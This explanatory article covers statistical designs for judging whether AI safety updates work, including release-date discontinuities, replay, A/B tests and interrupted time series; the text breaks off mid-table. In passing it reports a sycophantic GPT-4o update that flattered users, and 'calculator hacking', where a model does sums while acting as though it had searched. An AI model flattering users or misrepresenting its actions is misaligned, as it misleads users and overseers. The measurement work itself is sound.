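# Before-and-after comparisons of AI safety updates: when a release date can stand in for a randomised test

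## What a before-and-after comparison of a model update measures

A safety update is a change to an AI system already in public use, made to reduce harmful behaviour. A company may train the model further on examples of better answers (a fine-tune), rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation (the system prompt), add a filter that blocks certain outputs, or send certain conversations to a different model (a routing rule). Model updates of all kinds are frequent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

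An easy way to check whether a safety update worked is to count the bad answers in live traffic (users' real conversations with the system) in the weeks before and after the release date, and take the difference. Medical researchers do something similar when a clinic gives a new treatment to every patient who arrives after a certain day. Knaeble and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Temporal Discontinuity Trials and Randomization*, call this a temporal-discontinuity design, and the term also fits software updates.

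An A/B test is an expensive way to measure an update's effect. It is a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one over the same period. Zhang, Bui and colleagues ran one at Google Labs on an AI agent that designs app screens (*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, 2026). Software used each signed-in user's ID to assign them to one of 1,000 buckets. For most of the 54-day test, users in 100 buckets got a new feature and users in another 100 did not.

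### Two potential outcomes for one conversation

Suppose a user writes that the radio is sending him messages. Y(0) is 1 if the old model would give a bad answer and 0 if it would give a fine one, and Y(1) is the same score for the new model. Statisticians call these scores potential outcomes. The effect of the update on this conversation is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the update prevents a bad answer, 0 if it makes no difference and +1 if it causes one. But the user talked to only one of the models, so one of the scores is always missing. An analyst using live traffic can at best estimate the average effect over many conversations.

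The accuracy of that average depends on how conversations were divided between the two models. In *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Peng Ding simulates 500 patients whom a treatment harms by about half a point on average. If a doctor knows how the treatment would affect each patient and treats only those it won't harm, the treated patients score 2.17 points above the untreated. If the doctor flips a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. The coin flip is unrelated to the patients' characteristics, so the two groups match on average in severity, age and everything else that affects the outcome, including factors nobody measured.

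Real users also self-select. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft turned on at random for some devices and let other owners turn on themselves. The owners who opted in used their computers more. Even after careful statistical adjustment, the estimated fall in the outcome the feature targeted was 54% in the opt-in data, compared with 43% in the experiment.

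A before-and-after comparison doesn't assign people to the old or new model at random. Many of the same people use the system in both periods, but treating each person as her own control requires an assumption, which Ding illustrates with a headache. A woman has a headache, takes nothing, and still has it; later she takes an aspirin and it goes. The woman before and the woman after count as separate units with two potential outcomes each, and she has seen only two of the four. The headache might have gone anyway. Her inference holds only if her outcome without aspirin would have been the same at both times, which Ding calls "fundamentally untestable". Comparing the same users before and after a model update relies on the same assumption.

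### Why there is often no A/B test

Young and Dillon regard A/B tests as the surest way to learn what a product update does, but they say companies skip them because good experiments are slow and costly, and because a company cannot always force an update on people. Safety updates raise the opposite problem, since a company that believes it has a better way of answering suicidal users will hesitate to keep half of them on the old one. Sometimes the rollout is also too quick to leave a group on the old version for comparison. OpenAI began rolling out its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a Thursday and finished the next day.

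Outside researchers also cannot decide who gets which version of a company's product, and they usually cannot see its traffic. They can build their own chat window on top of the company's models and randomise there, but then they are testing people they recruited on a task they set.

An A/B test can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI ran one on that April update with a small number of users, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the new model, but it turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and reinforced their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Randomisation made the two groups' ratings and usage comparable, but none of the measures was suited to detecting sycophancy, a harm that users may well enjoy.

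### Fixed prompts, live traffic and what users do next

Someone who asks whether an update worked may have any of three outcomes in mind:

- the model's answer to a fixed prompt;
- the rate of bad answers in live traffic, where users choose the prompts;
- what users do afterwards, such as calling a helpline, coming back the next day or taking the question elsewhere.

Comparing two models' answers to fixed prompts does not require a release date. An analyst can run the old and new models on the same prompts, a procedure called replay, before any user has access to the new one. This gives both potential outcomes for each prompt, apart from the randomness in how models generate text, which repeated runs average out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying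 details. They cut each conversation off at one of the user's messages, had the candidate model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count the bad replies.

Live behaviour can still differ from behaviour in replays. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies in the replays but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 in live traffic. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a habit they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The live rate was 35.2, and the team attributed most of the error to differences between the replay set-up and the live system.

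The other limitation is that the people in a recording cannot react to the new model, and better engineering will not change that. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this can matter. They built an interface that randomly assigned 1,893 people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or one of two set-ups of its successor, DALL-E 3, and asked each person to recreate a target picture by writing at least ten prompts. People with the newer model got closer to the target. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they reproduced only 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they had seen what the better model could do.

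The 51% comes from a picture-copying task, which is very different from a conversation about suicide, so it should not be applied there. After a safety update, users' reactions could even reduce the benefit. If the new model refuses a request, the user may rephrase it until the model complies, and replaying only the first request would then overstate the protection. Comparing live traffic before and after the release date is therefore useful because it includes what users do next, which a replay cannot fully show.

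### What the raw difference contains

For those outcomes, the raw before-and-after difference is a sum:

raw difference = effect of the update + composition shift + simultaneous changes + drift

Composition shift is a change between the two periods in who uses the system or what they ask of it. A simultaneous change is anything else that changes at the release date, such as another feature, a news story or a new way of measuring. Drift is gradual change that was already happening regardless of the update, such as a seasonal trend.

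Composition shift alone can badly distort a before-and-after comparison. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of sensitive conversations are hard and 95% are easy, and that the old model answers 20% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones badly. The update halves both rates, but over the same weeks the share of hard conversations rises to 15% for unrelated reasons.

| | Hard share | Bad answers, hard | Bad answers, easy | Bad answers overall |
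|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, earlier traffic (observed) | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2.90% |
| New model, later traffic (observed) | 15% | 10% | 1% | 2.35% |
| New model, earlier traffic (never observed) | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1.45% |
| Old model, later traffic (never observed) | 15% | 20% | 2% | 4.70% |

The overall rate drops from 2.90% to 2.35%, a raw fall of 19%. With the old mix of conversations, the update would have cut it from 2.90% to 1.45%, a fall of 50%. The update lowered the rate by 1.45 percentage points and the harder traffic raised it by 0.90, leaving the observed fall of 0.55. If the hard share had risen a little above 21%, the update would have appeared to do harm. A change in traffic can also make an update look better than it is. If an update had no effect and the hard share fell from 5% to 1%, the company could report a 25% improvement.

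An analyst who can label each conversation hard or easy can correct for this by reweighting the later period to the earlier mix. Ding retells a well-known medical example of the same problem. A minor procedure for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%, yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had treated most of the large stones, which were harder to treat by either method. The size of each stone had been recorded, but conversations can also differ in ways that nobody has labelled, and reweighting can't correct for those differences.

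Real traffic does change this much. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy changes and the seasons among the causes. When they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour over successive GPT-5 models, the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the most changeable kinds varied more between models. They add that OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during this period, so changes in traffic may not explain all of the variation.

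An A/B test of Google Labs' design agent shows how large a simultaneous change can be. Midway through the test, the company moved the whole product to a newer model. Among users without the new feature, server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this drop as the upgrade's effect, because traffic and season had also changed. After the upgrade, the feature under test, an extra planning step, *raised* errors by about 16% compared with the control group in the same weeks. If Google had skipped the A/B test and launched the planning step for everyone on upgrade day, errors would have fallen from 1.303% to roughly 0.38%, and a before-and-after chart would have shown a 71% reduction that looked like the step's effect.

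Safety updates tend to combine several changes. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer substandard responses after retraining its default model. The same announcement described wider access to crisis hotlines, the re-routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminders to take breaks. An update can also change how the product's behaviour is measured. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), an evaluation of a deployed agent, scores moved after a large release that included a rewritten audio component. The evaluators could not tell from the scores whether the release had introduced a new kind of failure or the system had begun recording calls badly.

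Narrowing the window to a few days on either side of the release reduces the effects of drift and slow changes in the traffic. It doesn't remove the effect of another change made at the same time, such as a hotline banner that went live the same morning. The design therefore requires a continuity condition, which is that without the update, the expected outcome would not have jumped at that date.

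### Conversations that the update itself alters

In the worked example, the hard share rose for reasons unrelated to the update. If the update had caused the rise, even an A/B test could mislead an analyst who looked only at "sensitive conversations". A classifier usually identifies these from the whole exchange, including the model's replies, so the new model's replies can affect which conversations are counted.

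Suppose that each arm of an A/B test has the same number of distressed users. Under the old model, the classifier flags 1,000 of their conversations as serious, 100 of them severe and 900 mild. The new model calms users early in 600 of the mild conversations, so the classifier doesn't flag those. Both models answer badly in 20% of severe flagged conversations and 2% of mild ones. The old model therefore gives 38 bad answers in 1,000 flagged conversations (3.8%), and the new model gives 26 in 400 (6.5%). The published rate rises by more than two thirds even though the number of bad answers falls by almost a third.

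Ding gives the general reason, which is that a test restricted to flagged conversations compares those that would be flagged under the new model with those that would be flagged under the old one. These are different sets whenever the model influences which conversations are flagged. The same problem arises in clinical trials when researchers compare quality of life among survivors. A drug that keeps the frailest patients alive will look worse because those patients are included in the comparison. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) offers a solution for some settings, provided that the route from treatment to the selecting event is independent of the other causes of the outcome. The calming model fails that condition because a conversation's severity affects both whether the model can defuse it and how badly the model answers.

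Companies that run online experiments still have good reason to count only the users whom a change could have affected, because the others add noise. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes this method, called *triggered analysis*. It is harmless when the trigger selects users the same way in both arms. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) describes a case where it does not. If analysts can identify treated users only after their devices have downloaded the new configuration, and compare them with all control users, randomisation no longer protects the result from bias.

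For a safety update, the safer denominators are those the new model cannot influence, such as all users in each arm, or conversations that the classifier selects from the user's opening message alone. Opening messages meet this condition only in a user's first conversation with the new version, because the model's replies in that conversation may affect how she opens later ones.

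## The conditions under which a release date identifies an effect

A trustworthy before-and-after comparison needs a good denominator and must also meet the continuity condition. This condition comes from regression discontinuity, a method for cases in which a known rule, rather than chance, decides who gets a treatment.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, illustrate the method with Head Start, an American social-services programme. In 1965, only counties with a poverty rate above 59.1984% got help applying for Head Start money. The poorest and richest counties differ in many ways that affect child mortality, but a county at 59.3% should be much like one at 59.1%, so researchers compared child mortality in counties just above and below the cutoff.

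The poverty rate is the score and 59.1984% is the cutoff. The method requires that average mortality would not jump at the cutoff if no county got help, and would not jump there if every county did. It also requires some counties close to the cutoff on both sides. The gap between the observed averages just above and just below the cutoff is then the average effect for counties at the cutoff.

Both curves may slope, as long as they don't jump. A stricter version of the method, called local randomisation, assumes that within some small window, chance decides the scores and the score doesn't affect the outcome, so the curves are flat there. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) recommends it mainly as a check on the ordinary version when the score is continuous, because its assumptions are stronger.

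### When the score is a date

For a safety update, the score is the time at which a conversation starts and the cutoff is the release date. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, examined 14 economic studies that used a date as the cutoff, many of them about air pollution or traffic. They argue that the design is less like an experiment than its name suggests. Policy dates aren't chosen at random, so it is hard to regard the days around a change as randomly assigned. It is also harder to add data near the cutoff. A researcher studying a poverty cutoff can look for more counties near it, but a city has only one average pollution level per day, so a larger sample has to include days further from the change.

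This problem remains for chatbots, even though a popular system has a huge number of conversations within an hour of any release, because all of Tuesday's conversations share Tuesday's news and outages. A million conversations can be enough to estimate Tuesday's rate and Wednesday's rate almost exactly, but not to tell how much the two would have differed without the release. Hausman and Rapson make the same point about studies that cover many places but have one common start date.

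They exclude one kind of study from their criticism. In Koichiro Ito's work on an electricity rebate, customers qualified if they had opened their accounts before a certain date. That date was set long after it had passed, so nobody could have timed an account to qualify, and there were many customers on both sides of it. A software company could do the same by giving a new model only to accounts opened before some past date, then comparing accounts from either side of that date over the same weeks. An ordinary release doesn't allow this comparison. Knaeble and Kummerfeld's parameter K is meant to measure how close ordinary arrival times come to random assignment.

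### What has to hold at the release date

The outcome expected under the old model must not jump at the release date. This condition can fail if the old model's behaviour changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to several chatbots every day for a month. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its predecessor Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally than usual. An analyst who used that week as the baseline would have compared the new model with the old one behaving unusually.

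The new model's expected outcome should not jump at the release date either, though this is harder to picture because nobody outside the company used the new model before then. Suppose a crisis-hotline tool goes live on the same day and only the new model can call it. The old model's curve stays smooth, but the observed jump combines the effects of the new model and the tool. Leventer and Nevo (2024), in *Correcting Invalid Regression Discontinuity Designs Using Multiple Time-Period Data*, show that smoothness of the untreated curve is enough to estimate the effect on those just past the cutoff. Here that would be the effect of the model and tool together on people who arrive just after the release. To attribute the jump to the model alone, the new model's curve must be smooth too.

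A release date identifies an effect only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the cutoff. During the study of political questions, the French company Mistral changed its chat interface in the middle of the month, and its chatbot's answers changed for the rest of the month. Someone who knew only the date could easily have attributed this to a new model. The day of the week can also affect the outcome. Hausman and Rapson point out that if a policy starts on a Monday, pollution will jump from Sunday to Monday anyway, and all but one of their 14 studies adjusted for weekdays or similar breaks. People probably also use chatbots differently at weekends, so comparing the day before a release with the day after is unreliable.

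The grader, whether a person or an automated classifier, must stay the same. A company that has replaced its grader can regrade both periods with the new one if it kept the old conversations. Even an unchanged grader may be less accurate on the new model's style of writing. Suppose that 3% of answers are bad under both models, but the grader catches 90% of the old model's bad answers and only 60% of the new model's, which are more politely worded. The measured rate falls from 2.7% to 1.8%, an apparent improvement of a third. Human checks on a sample from each model would reveal the problem.

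A release date identifies an effect only if users do not change their behaviour in anticipation of the update. If a company announces on Monday that Thursday's version will refuse certain requests, some people will make those requests on Tuesday and Wednesday. The bad-answer rate then rises just before the release, and the fall afterwards exaggerates the effect. The old model's effects must also not carry over into the new period. A conversation that began badly under the old model may continue under the new one, and users who left because of the old model are missing from the later figures. Counting only conversations that start after the release excludes the carried-over conversations but does not account for the missing users.

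### The regression and its window

The textbook chapter *Temporal Discontinuity Designs* gives the standard regression for a narrow window around the cutoff. In slightly different letters, it is:

Y = a + tD + b(time − c) + g(time − c)D + error

- Y is the outcome, such as the day's rate of bad answers, and c is the release date.
- D is 0 before the release and 1 from the release onwards.
- a is the level that the old model's trend line reaches at the release date.
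- t is the jump at the release date, which is the estimated effect.
- b is the daily trend before the release.
- g is the change in that trend afterwards.
- The error is everything else that moved the outcome that day.

The analyst fits the equation only to days within a distance h of the release. This distance is called the bandwidth.

The trend terms can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the old model's rate is falling by 2 bad answers per 10,000 conversations each day and reaches 300 at the release date. The update immediately lowers the rate by 20 without changing the trend. The rate averages 329 over the 28 days before the release and 253 over the next 28. The raw difference is −76, but drift accounts for 56 of that drop. The regression would estimate a jump of −20 if the trend is a straight line.

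A narrow window makes a straight line more plausible but leaves few days to fit it to. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend straight lines or gentle curves, usually with more weight on observations near the cutoff. They also recommend choosing the bandwidth with a formula that minimises the expected squared error, so that analysts cannot pick the window that gives the result they want. Some bias remains at that bandwidth because the lines are approximations. Cattaneo and Titiunik roughly calculate that, as a result, a conventional 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 80% of the time. Their preferred interval corrects for the bias and is wider. These methods were designed for samples with many units near the cutoff, so they are poorly suited to 28 daily rates on each side.

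Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, tested how much such choices can matter. They took a study Cassee had co-written on whether automatic code testing changed how programmers in 685 software projects reviewed each other's work, and re-ran it with 3,072 combinations of defensible choices, such as the length of the periods and the number of days left out around the change. They call this a multiverse analysis. Only six combinations reproduced the published findings. Changing the period length alone altered the outcome in 86.3% of cases.

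The match rate of six in 3,072 makes the method look worse than it is. A match had to reproduce the sign and significance of 12 coefficients, and in about a third of the combinations at least one model could not be fitted. All six matches used 45-day periods, whereas the original study used 30-day ones, so the re-run may have differed from the original in some other way. But in another third of the combinations, at least one result contradicted the published one, which is reason enough for a company to fix its window before looking at the outcome.

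### Extrapolating a long trend

Interrupted time series analysis uses almost the same equation but a different source of evidence. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* as fitting a trend to the whole period before the change and projecting it forward. The projection estimates what would have happened without the change, and the effect is the gap between this projection and the observed series.

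The narrow-window design assumes that the days on either side of the release are comparable, while interrupted time series assumes that the old trend would have continued for as long as the analyst wants to measure the effect. But interrupted time series can estimate an effect that builds up or fades, with t + gd as the estimate d days after the release. In the invented example above, the old trend would take the rate from 300 to 180 after 60 days, which is possible. After 150 days the rate would reach zero and then turn negative, so the assumption must fail by then, and the analyst can't tell when from the data collected before the release.

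### Hausman and Rapson's objections

Hausman and Rapson mainly object that studies described as regression discontinuity often depend on data far from the cutoff. Most of the 14 studies they reviewed used at least two years of data, and several used eight or more, which leaves plenty of time for other things to change. To test how a narrower window affects the estimates, they took ozone readings from 108 monitors, added an artificial fall of 0.2 in log concentration (about 18%) and tried to recover it. Fitting straight lines to 30 days of data on each side gave an average estimate of −0.19, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.29, larger than the effect itself. Fitting a flexible curve to eight years of data reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. This makes a long window tempting, and in this test it was also accurate, because the effect was constant and the model was right.

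The eight-year curve did worse when the effect changed over time. Hausman and Rapson made the artificial fall disappear after a year, so the short-run effect was −0.2 and the long-run effect was zero. The curve gave an average estimate of −0.27, which is outside that range, because it had bent to fit the later recovery and so exaggerated the jump. The 30-day lines still gave −0.19.

Short-run and long-run effects also differ when the outcome depends on its own past values. If half of each day's pollution is still in the air the next day, a rule that immediately lowers pollution by 0.2 will eventually lower it by 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. In simulations where the fitted models ignored this build-up, the long curve and the 30-day lines both gave estimates near −0.4. When 90% remained from day to day, the eventual effect was −2.0, but the 30-day lines averaged −0.65, between the immediate and eventual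 effects. Something similar could happen with a chatbot if the answer a user gets today affects what she asks tomorrow.

#### Serial correlation

Even if today's outcome does not cause tomorrow's, the two tend to be similar. A news story that brings distressed users on Monday will probably bring some on Tuesday. Because of this serial correlation, each extra day adds less information than an independent observation would.

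Suppose that the correlation between one day and the next is 0.6, and that it fades by the same factor with each further day. The number of independent observations that would estimate a mean equally well is approximately:

n × (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 60 × 0.25 = 15

So a mean of 60 daily values is about as precise as a mean of 15 independent ones, and its true standard error is about twice what a formula for independent days would give. For a jump estimated by regression, the standard error grows by a different factor, because the regression also estimates slopes.

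A correlation of 0.6 is high but not rare. Turner and colleagues reviewed published interrupted time series and found a median correlation of 0.2, with a quarter of the series at about 0.6 or above. In their simulations, most methods gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, and the popular Newey–West correction was only slightly better than no correction. Durbin–Watson, the usual test for serial correlation, often missed it. With 48 data points and a true correlation of 0.2, the test detected the correlation in 7% of simulations and wrongly ruled it out in 63%.

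The choice of statistical method can determine whether an effect is statistically significant. Turner and colleagues re-analysed a hospital's switch to cleaning rooms with bleach, using 10 months of infection rates before the switch and 24 months after. The estimated immediate fall was similar under every method, between 0.37 and 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days, but the p-value ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. They prefer restricted maximum likelihood for all but very short series.

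#### Sorting tests

When a score determines who gets a treatment, analysts can check whether people manipulated it. The standard check, the McCrary test, looks for an unusual number of observations just past the cutoff. If unusually many students score just above a pass mark, for example, some of them may have had help. Hausman and Rapson point out that the test can't detect manipulation in a daily series, which has exactly one observation per day whatever people do. Any anticipation or avoidance therefore becomes part of the estimated effect.

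A company with access to individual conversations can do a little better by counting arrivals by the hour. But publicity may raise the count at a release even if nobody timed their visit, and the count may stay steady while one kind of user replaces another. Leventer and Nevo note that such tests measure how many units are near the cutoff, not which ones.

### Their remedies

Hausman and Rapson recommend seven checks. The table shows how each applies to a model release and the share of their 14 studies that used it.

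| Check | Use for a model release | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the data with several trend lines | Plot daily bad-answer rates with straight and curved trends | 79% |
| Vary the bandwidth and the shape of the trend | Repeat the analysis with two, four and eight weeks | 79% did at least one; 43% did both |
| Run placebo tests | Try placebo dates, or regions that kept the old model | 29% |
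| Look for jumps in other variables | Test the language and topic of users' opening messages | 36% |
| Leave out the days nearest the cutoff (a "donut") | Drop release day and the days around it | 14% |
| Test for dependence on past outcomes | Check whether one day's rate predicts the next under the old model | 14% |
| Remove known patterns first ("augmented local linear") | Estimate weekday and seasonal effects from a long record, then fit a short window to what remains | 14% |

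The last of these is their own proposal, and in their ozone test it reduced the standard deviation of the 30-day estimates only modestly, from 0.29 to 0.26. The donut removes the days on which people were rushing to use the old model or trying out the new one, but the analyst must then extend the trend lines across the gap.

Hausman and Rapson say that passing every check is necessary but not sufficient. When there is only one series, they regard the design as closer to an event study or a plain before-and-after analysis than to a randomised trial. The economist Francis Diebold explains in his blog post *regression discontinuity and event* (2017) that in an event study, the analyst models the period before an event, forecasts the period after it, and attributes any systematic forecast error to the event. The method is fairly convincing in finance, where prices arrive so often that the window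 can be very short. Diebold considers wide windows very challenging, though not hopeless.

Using fixed prompts makes a model release more like the finance case. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) repeatedly asked several models the same questions. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on 2–3 October 2024, when OpenAI's service moved from the May version to the August version, but the other models' answers showed no such change. Because the researchers supplied the questions, a shift in the mix of users could not have caused the change, as it could in live traffic.

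### When only some sessions switch

A release often reaches only part of the traffic at first. Suppose that 60% of sessions move to the new model at the release date, the others stay on the old one for now, and the overall rate of bad answers drops by 1.2 percentage points. If the whole drop comes from the sessions that moved, the effect on them is:

−1.2 / 0.60 = −2.0 percentage points

Cattaneo and Titiunik call this a fuzzy design. The estimate is the jump in the outcome at release divided by the jump in the share of sessions on the new model. If 10% of sessions had already been using a preview, the jump in share would be 0.50 and the estimate would be −2.4.

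The division is valid only if several assumptions hold in addition to a smooth trend in the outcome. Without the release, the share of sessions on the new model must not have jumped. The release must not move anyone from the new model back to the old one. It must also affect the outcome only through the model that answers, which would be false if the announcement made people on the old model more careful about what they asked. Under these assumptions, −2.0 is the average effect for sessions that switched because of the release. If paying customers got the new model first, this estimate applies to them and may not hold for everyone else.

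Dividing by 0.60 also magnifies errors. If a new hotline banner lowered the rate by 0.3 points in all sessions on the same day, the model accounts for only 0.9 of the 1.2 points. The model's true effect is then −0.9/0.60 = −1.5, not −2.0, so the banner's 0.3 points cause an error of 0.5. In the August 2024 draft of their paper, Leventer and Nevo show that correcting such an error is harder in a fuzzy design. If some people already had the treatment before the cutoff, the analyst needs data both from periods when nobody had it and from periods when everybody did.

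### Whose effect, and for how long

If all the conditions hold, the jump t is the average immediate effect on people who arrive around the release. These people may not be typical users, because a publicised release attracts enthusiasts and people who want to test its limits. A narrower window gives them more weight. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe this kind of limitation for regression discontinuity in general, which can be convincing at the cutoff but gives no estimate away from it without further assumptions.

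A release's lasting effect may be smaller than its immediate effect if users gradually find wordings that get past a safety update, or larger if people are slow to adopt something new. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked em-dashes, a punctuation mark associated with AI writing, in medical preprints. From the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, the share of preprints containing them stayed at about 4% for three quarters. It doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. A comparison over a narrow window around the release would have shown no effect. A longer window includes the rise, but also every later model and every other change in how researchers write.

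### Subtracting the jump seen on other occasions

When something else is known to change at the cutoff, data from other periods may show how much it matters. Leventer and Nevo develop this idea, which economists call difference-in-discontinuities, using Italian towns. Mayors of towns with at least 5,000 residents earn higher salaries, and from 2001 the national fiscal rules also changed at 5,000. The jump in town finances at 5,000 residents in 2001 therefore combines the effects of salaries and rules. In 2000, only salaries changed at that threshold. If the salary effect was the same in both years, subtracting the 2000 jump from the 2001 jump leaves the effect of the rules.

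The same arithmetic could be adapted to model releases, with hours since release as the score and each release as a separate period. Suppose two earlier releases, equally spaced and with no safety changes, raised the bad-answer rate by 0.3 and then 0.4 points because publicity brought in curious visitors. The next release includes a safety update, and the rate falls by 0.9 points. If publicity always has the same effect, the best guess for that effect is the average, 0.35, and the update's effect is −0.9 − 0.35 = −1.25 points. If the effect of publicity is growing steadily, its next value would be 0.5, and the estimate for the update becomes −1.4 points.

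With only two earlier releases, there is no way to check whether the growth is steady. The correction also adds noise. If the three jumps are independent and equally precise, the corrected estimate's standard error is about 1.2 times that of a single jump under the constant assumption and about 2.4 times under the steady-growth assumption.

The earlier releases must also have had no effect of their own on safety, and the mix of people near each release must be similar. Leventer and Nevo's example fails a test of this second kind of condition because 102 of the 1,122 towns grew past the cutoff over time, so the towns just above it were not a stable group. Dropping those 102 towns did not help because it left a gap in the data where the method needs observations.

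The approach suits disturbances that recur. If a company releases an update on a Monday, it can estimate the usual weekend-to-Monday jump from many ordinary Mondays and subtract it. It can't do this for a hotline banner that went live only once, on the same morning as the update, because there is no earlier jump to measure.

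## Measuring how close arrival times come to random assignment

The continuity condition can hold even if the people who arrive before a release differ from those who arrive after it, as long as the difference is gradual. A randomised trial goes further by making the two groups match on average. Knaeble and Kummerfeld ask when chance events in everyday life could replace deliberate randomisation, and they propose a number, K, to measure how close those events come to random assignment.

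### Arrival time as a lottery

In their model, everyone in a region who might need treatment for a disease has a random presentation time, which is when they would turn up at the clinic. Some people tend to come earlier than others, but each person's time is independent of everyone else's. The study runs from time t_s to time t_e, and a fixed share of the patients, the last to arrive, get the new treatment.

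Suppose four patients, A, B, C and D, arrive one at a time, and the last two get the new treatment. A randomised trial would give each of the six possible pairs an equal chance of getting it. Knaeble and Kummerfeld call a before-and-after comparison equivalent to a randomised trial if every possible group of late arrivals is equally likely. If D always comes last, this *equivalence condition* fails, because the three pairs without D can never occur.

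They argue that if the condition holds, the results are as valid as those of a randomised trial. This is right as far as the patients are concerned, because the late arrivals would be a random draw from all of them.

But a study happens only once, in one order, so nobody can observe how likely the other orders were. K is a practical substitute:

K = σ² / (t_e − t_s)

Each person's arrival time has a variance, and σ² is the smallest of these variances in the population. Knaeble and Kummerfeld say the equivalence condition approximately holds when K is large, but they give no proof and no threshold for "large". The intuition is reasonable, because if a patient could easily have come months earlier or later and the study lasts two weeks, which side of the cutoff she falls on is mostly luck.

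### The Crohn's disease study

Knaeble and Kummerfeld give the example of a Japanese study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The study reported remission in 96% of patients on a plant-based diet, compared with 30% to 60% in studies of other treatments. A randomised trial in the United States found remission rates of 43.5% on a Mediterranean diet and 46.5% on another diet that restricts carbohydrates. Knaeble and Kummerfeld ask what could justify choosing the plant-based diet when its higher remission rate comes from a study with a weaker design.

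K does not provide the justification here. Patients often have symptoms for several years before a doctor diagnoses Crohn's disease, so a large σ² is plausible. But the study ran for 12 years (2003 to 2015), which Knaeble and Kummerfeld judge too long for K to be large enough, though they don't calculate a value. The study also had no control group, since every patient got the diet, and they suggest that other Japanese trials might serve as one. The example shows how they would use K but doesn't test whether it works.

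They would prefer a study over a short period around the cutoff, in which the first half of a sequence of patients gets a conventional treatment and the second half gets the new one. Several clinics could each choose their own cutoff and pool the patients who arrived close to it, which would give a larger sample without a longer window. But a software release that reaches the whole world at once has only one cutoff.

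### Problems with K

The calculations in this part are not in Knaeble and Kummerfeld's paper.

K is measured in units of time, because it is a squared time divided by a time. A K of 5 days is the same as a K of 120 hours or 0.014 years. K can only be large compared with some other length of time, and the definition doesn't specify one.

The paper's definition of K also conflicts with how the paper uses it. The formal setup assumes that all arrival times fall inside the study window. If the window has length L, the variance cannot exceed L²/4, so K cannot exceed L/4. If people are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the variance is L²/12 and K is L/12. Under this definition, a longer study allows a larger K, but the paper says that 12 years made K too small.

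A large K does not guarantee random assignment either. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users come near the end of the window with probability 0.1 and near the start otherwise, while the other half come near the end with probability 0.9. Both kinds of user have a variance of about:

0.1 × 0.9 × L² = 0.09L²

This is above the value for people who arrive at a uniformly random moment, which is L²/12, or about 0.083L². K is therefore higher than in a population where the equivalence condition holds exactly. However, one kind of user is nine times as likely as the other to get the new model. If the early kind get bad answers 1% of the time and the late kind 3%, whichever model they use, the measured rate will be 1.2% before the cutoff and 2.8% after it, so an update that did nothing would appear to have more than doubled the rate.

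A small K can also be harmless. If a thousand people all plan to log on at nine o'clock, give or take a minute, and their delays follow the same distribution, every order of arrival is equally likely. The last 500 to arrive are then a random half, even though K is close to zero. K is also fragile because it is the smallest variance in the population. One user whose program sends a prompt at noon every Monday has almost no variance, which is enough to bring K close to zero.

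#### A reading that works better

K makes more sense if arrival times can range far beyond the study window. Suppose that a person's arrival time follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, centred μ days after the cutoff, and that the cutoff is in the middle of a window of L days. At x days after the cutoff, the height of the curve is proportional to:

exp(−x²/2σ²) × exp(μx/σ²)

The left-hand factor is the same on both sides of the cutoff and stays close to 1 if the window is short compared with σ. The right-hand factor makes one side more likely than the other. Adding it up over each half of the window gives the odds that a person who arrives during the study arrives after the cutoff:

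odds ≈ exp(μL/2σ²), so log-odds ≈ μL/2σ² = μ/(2K)

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, so K has to be large compared with μ, the distance between the cutoff and the time the person would usually have arrived. The table gives the chance of arriving after the cutoff when σ is 10 days, calculated from the full normal curve.

| Centre of the person's arrival curve | 2-day window (K = 50 days) | 20-day window (K = 5 days) |
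|---|---|---|
| At the cutoff | 0.50 | 0.50 |
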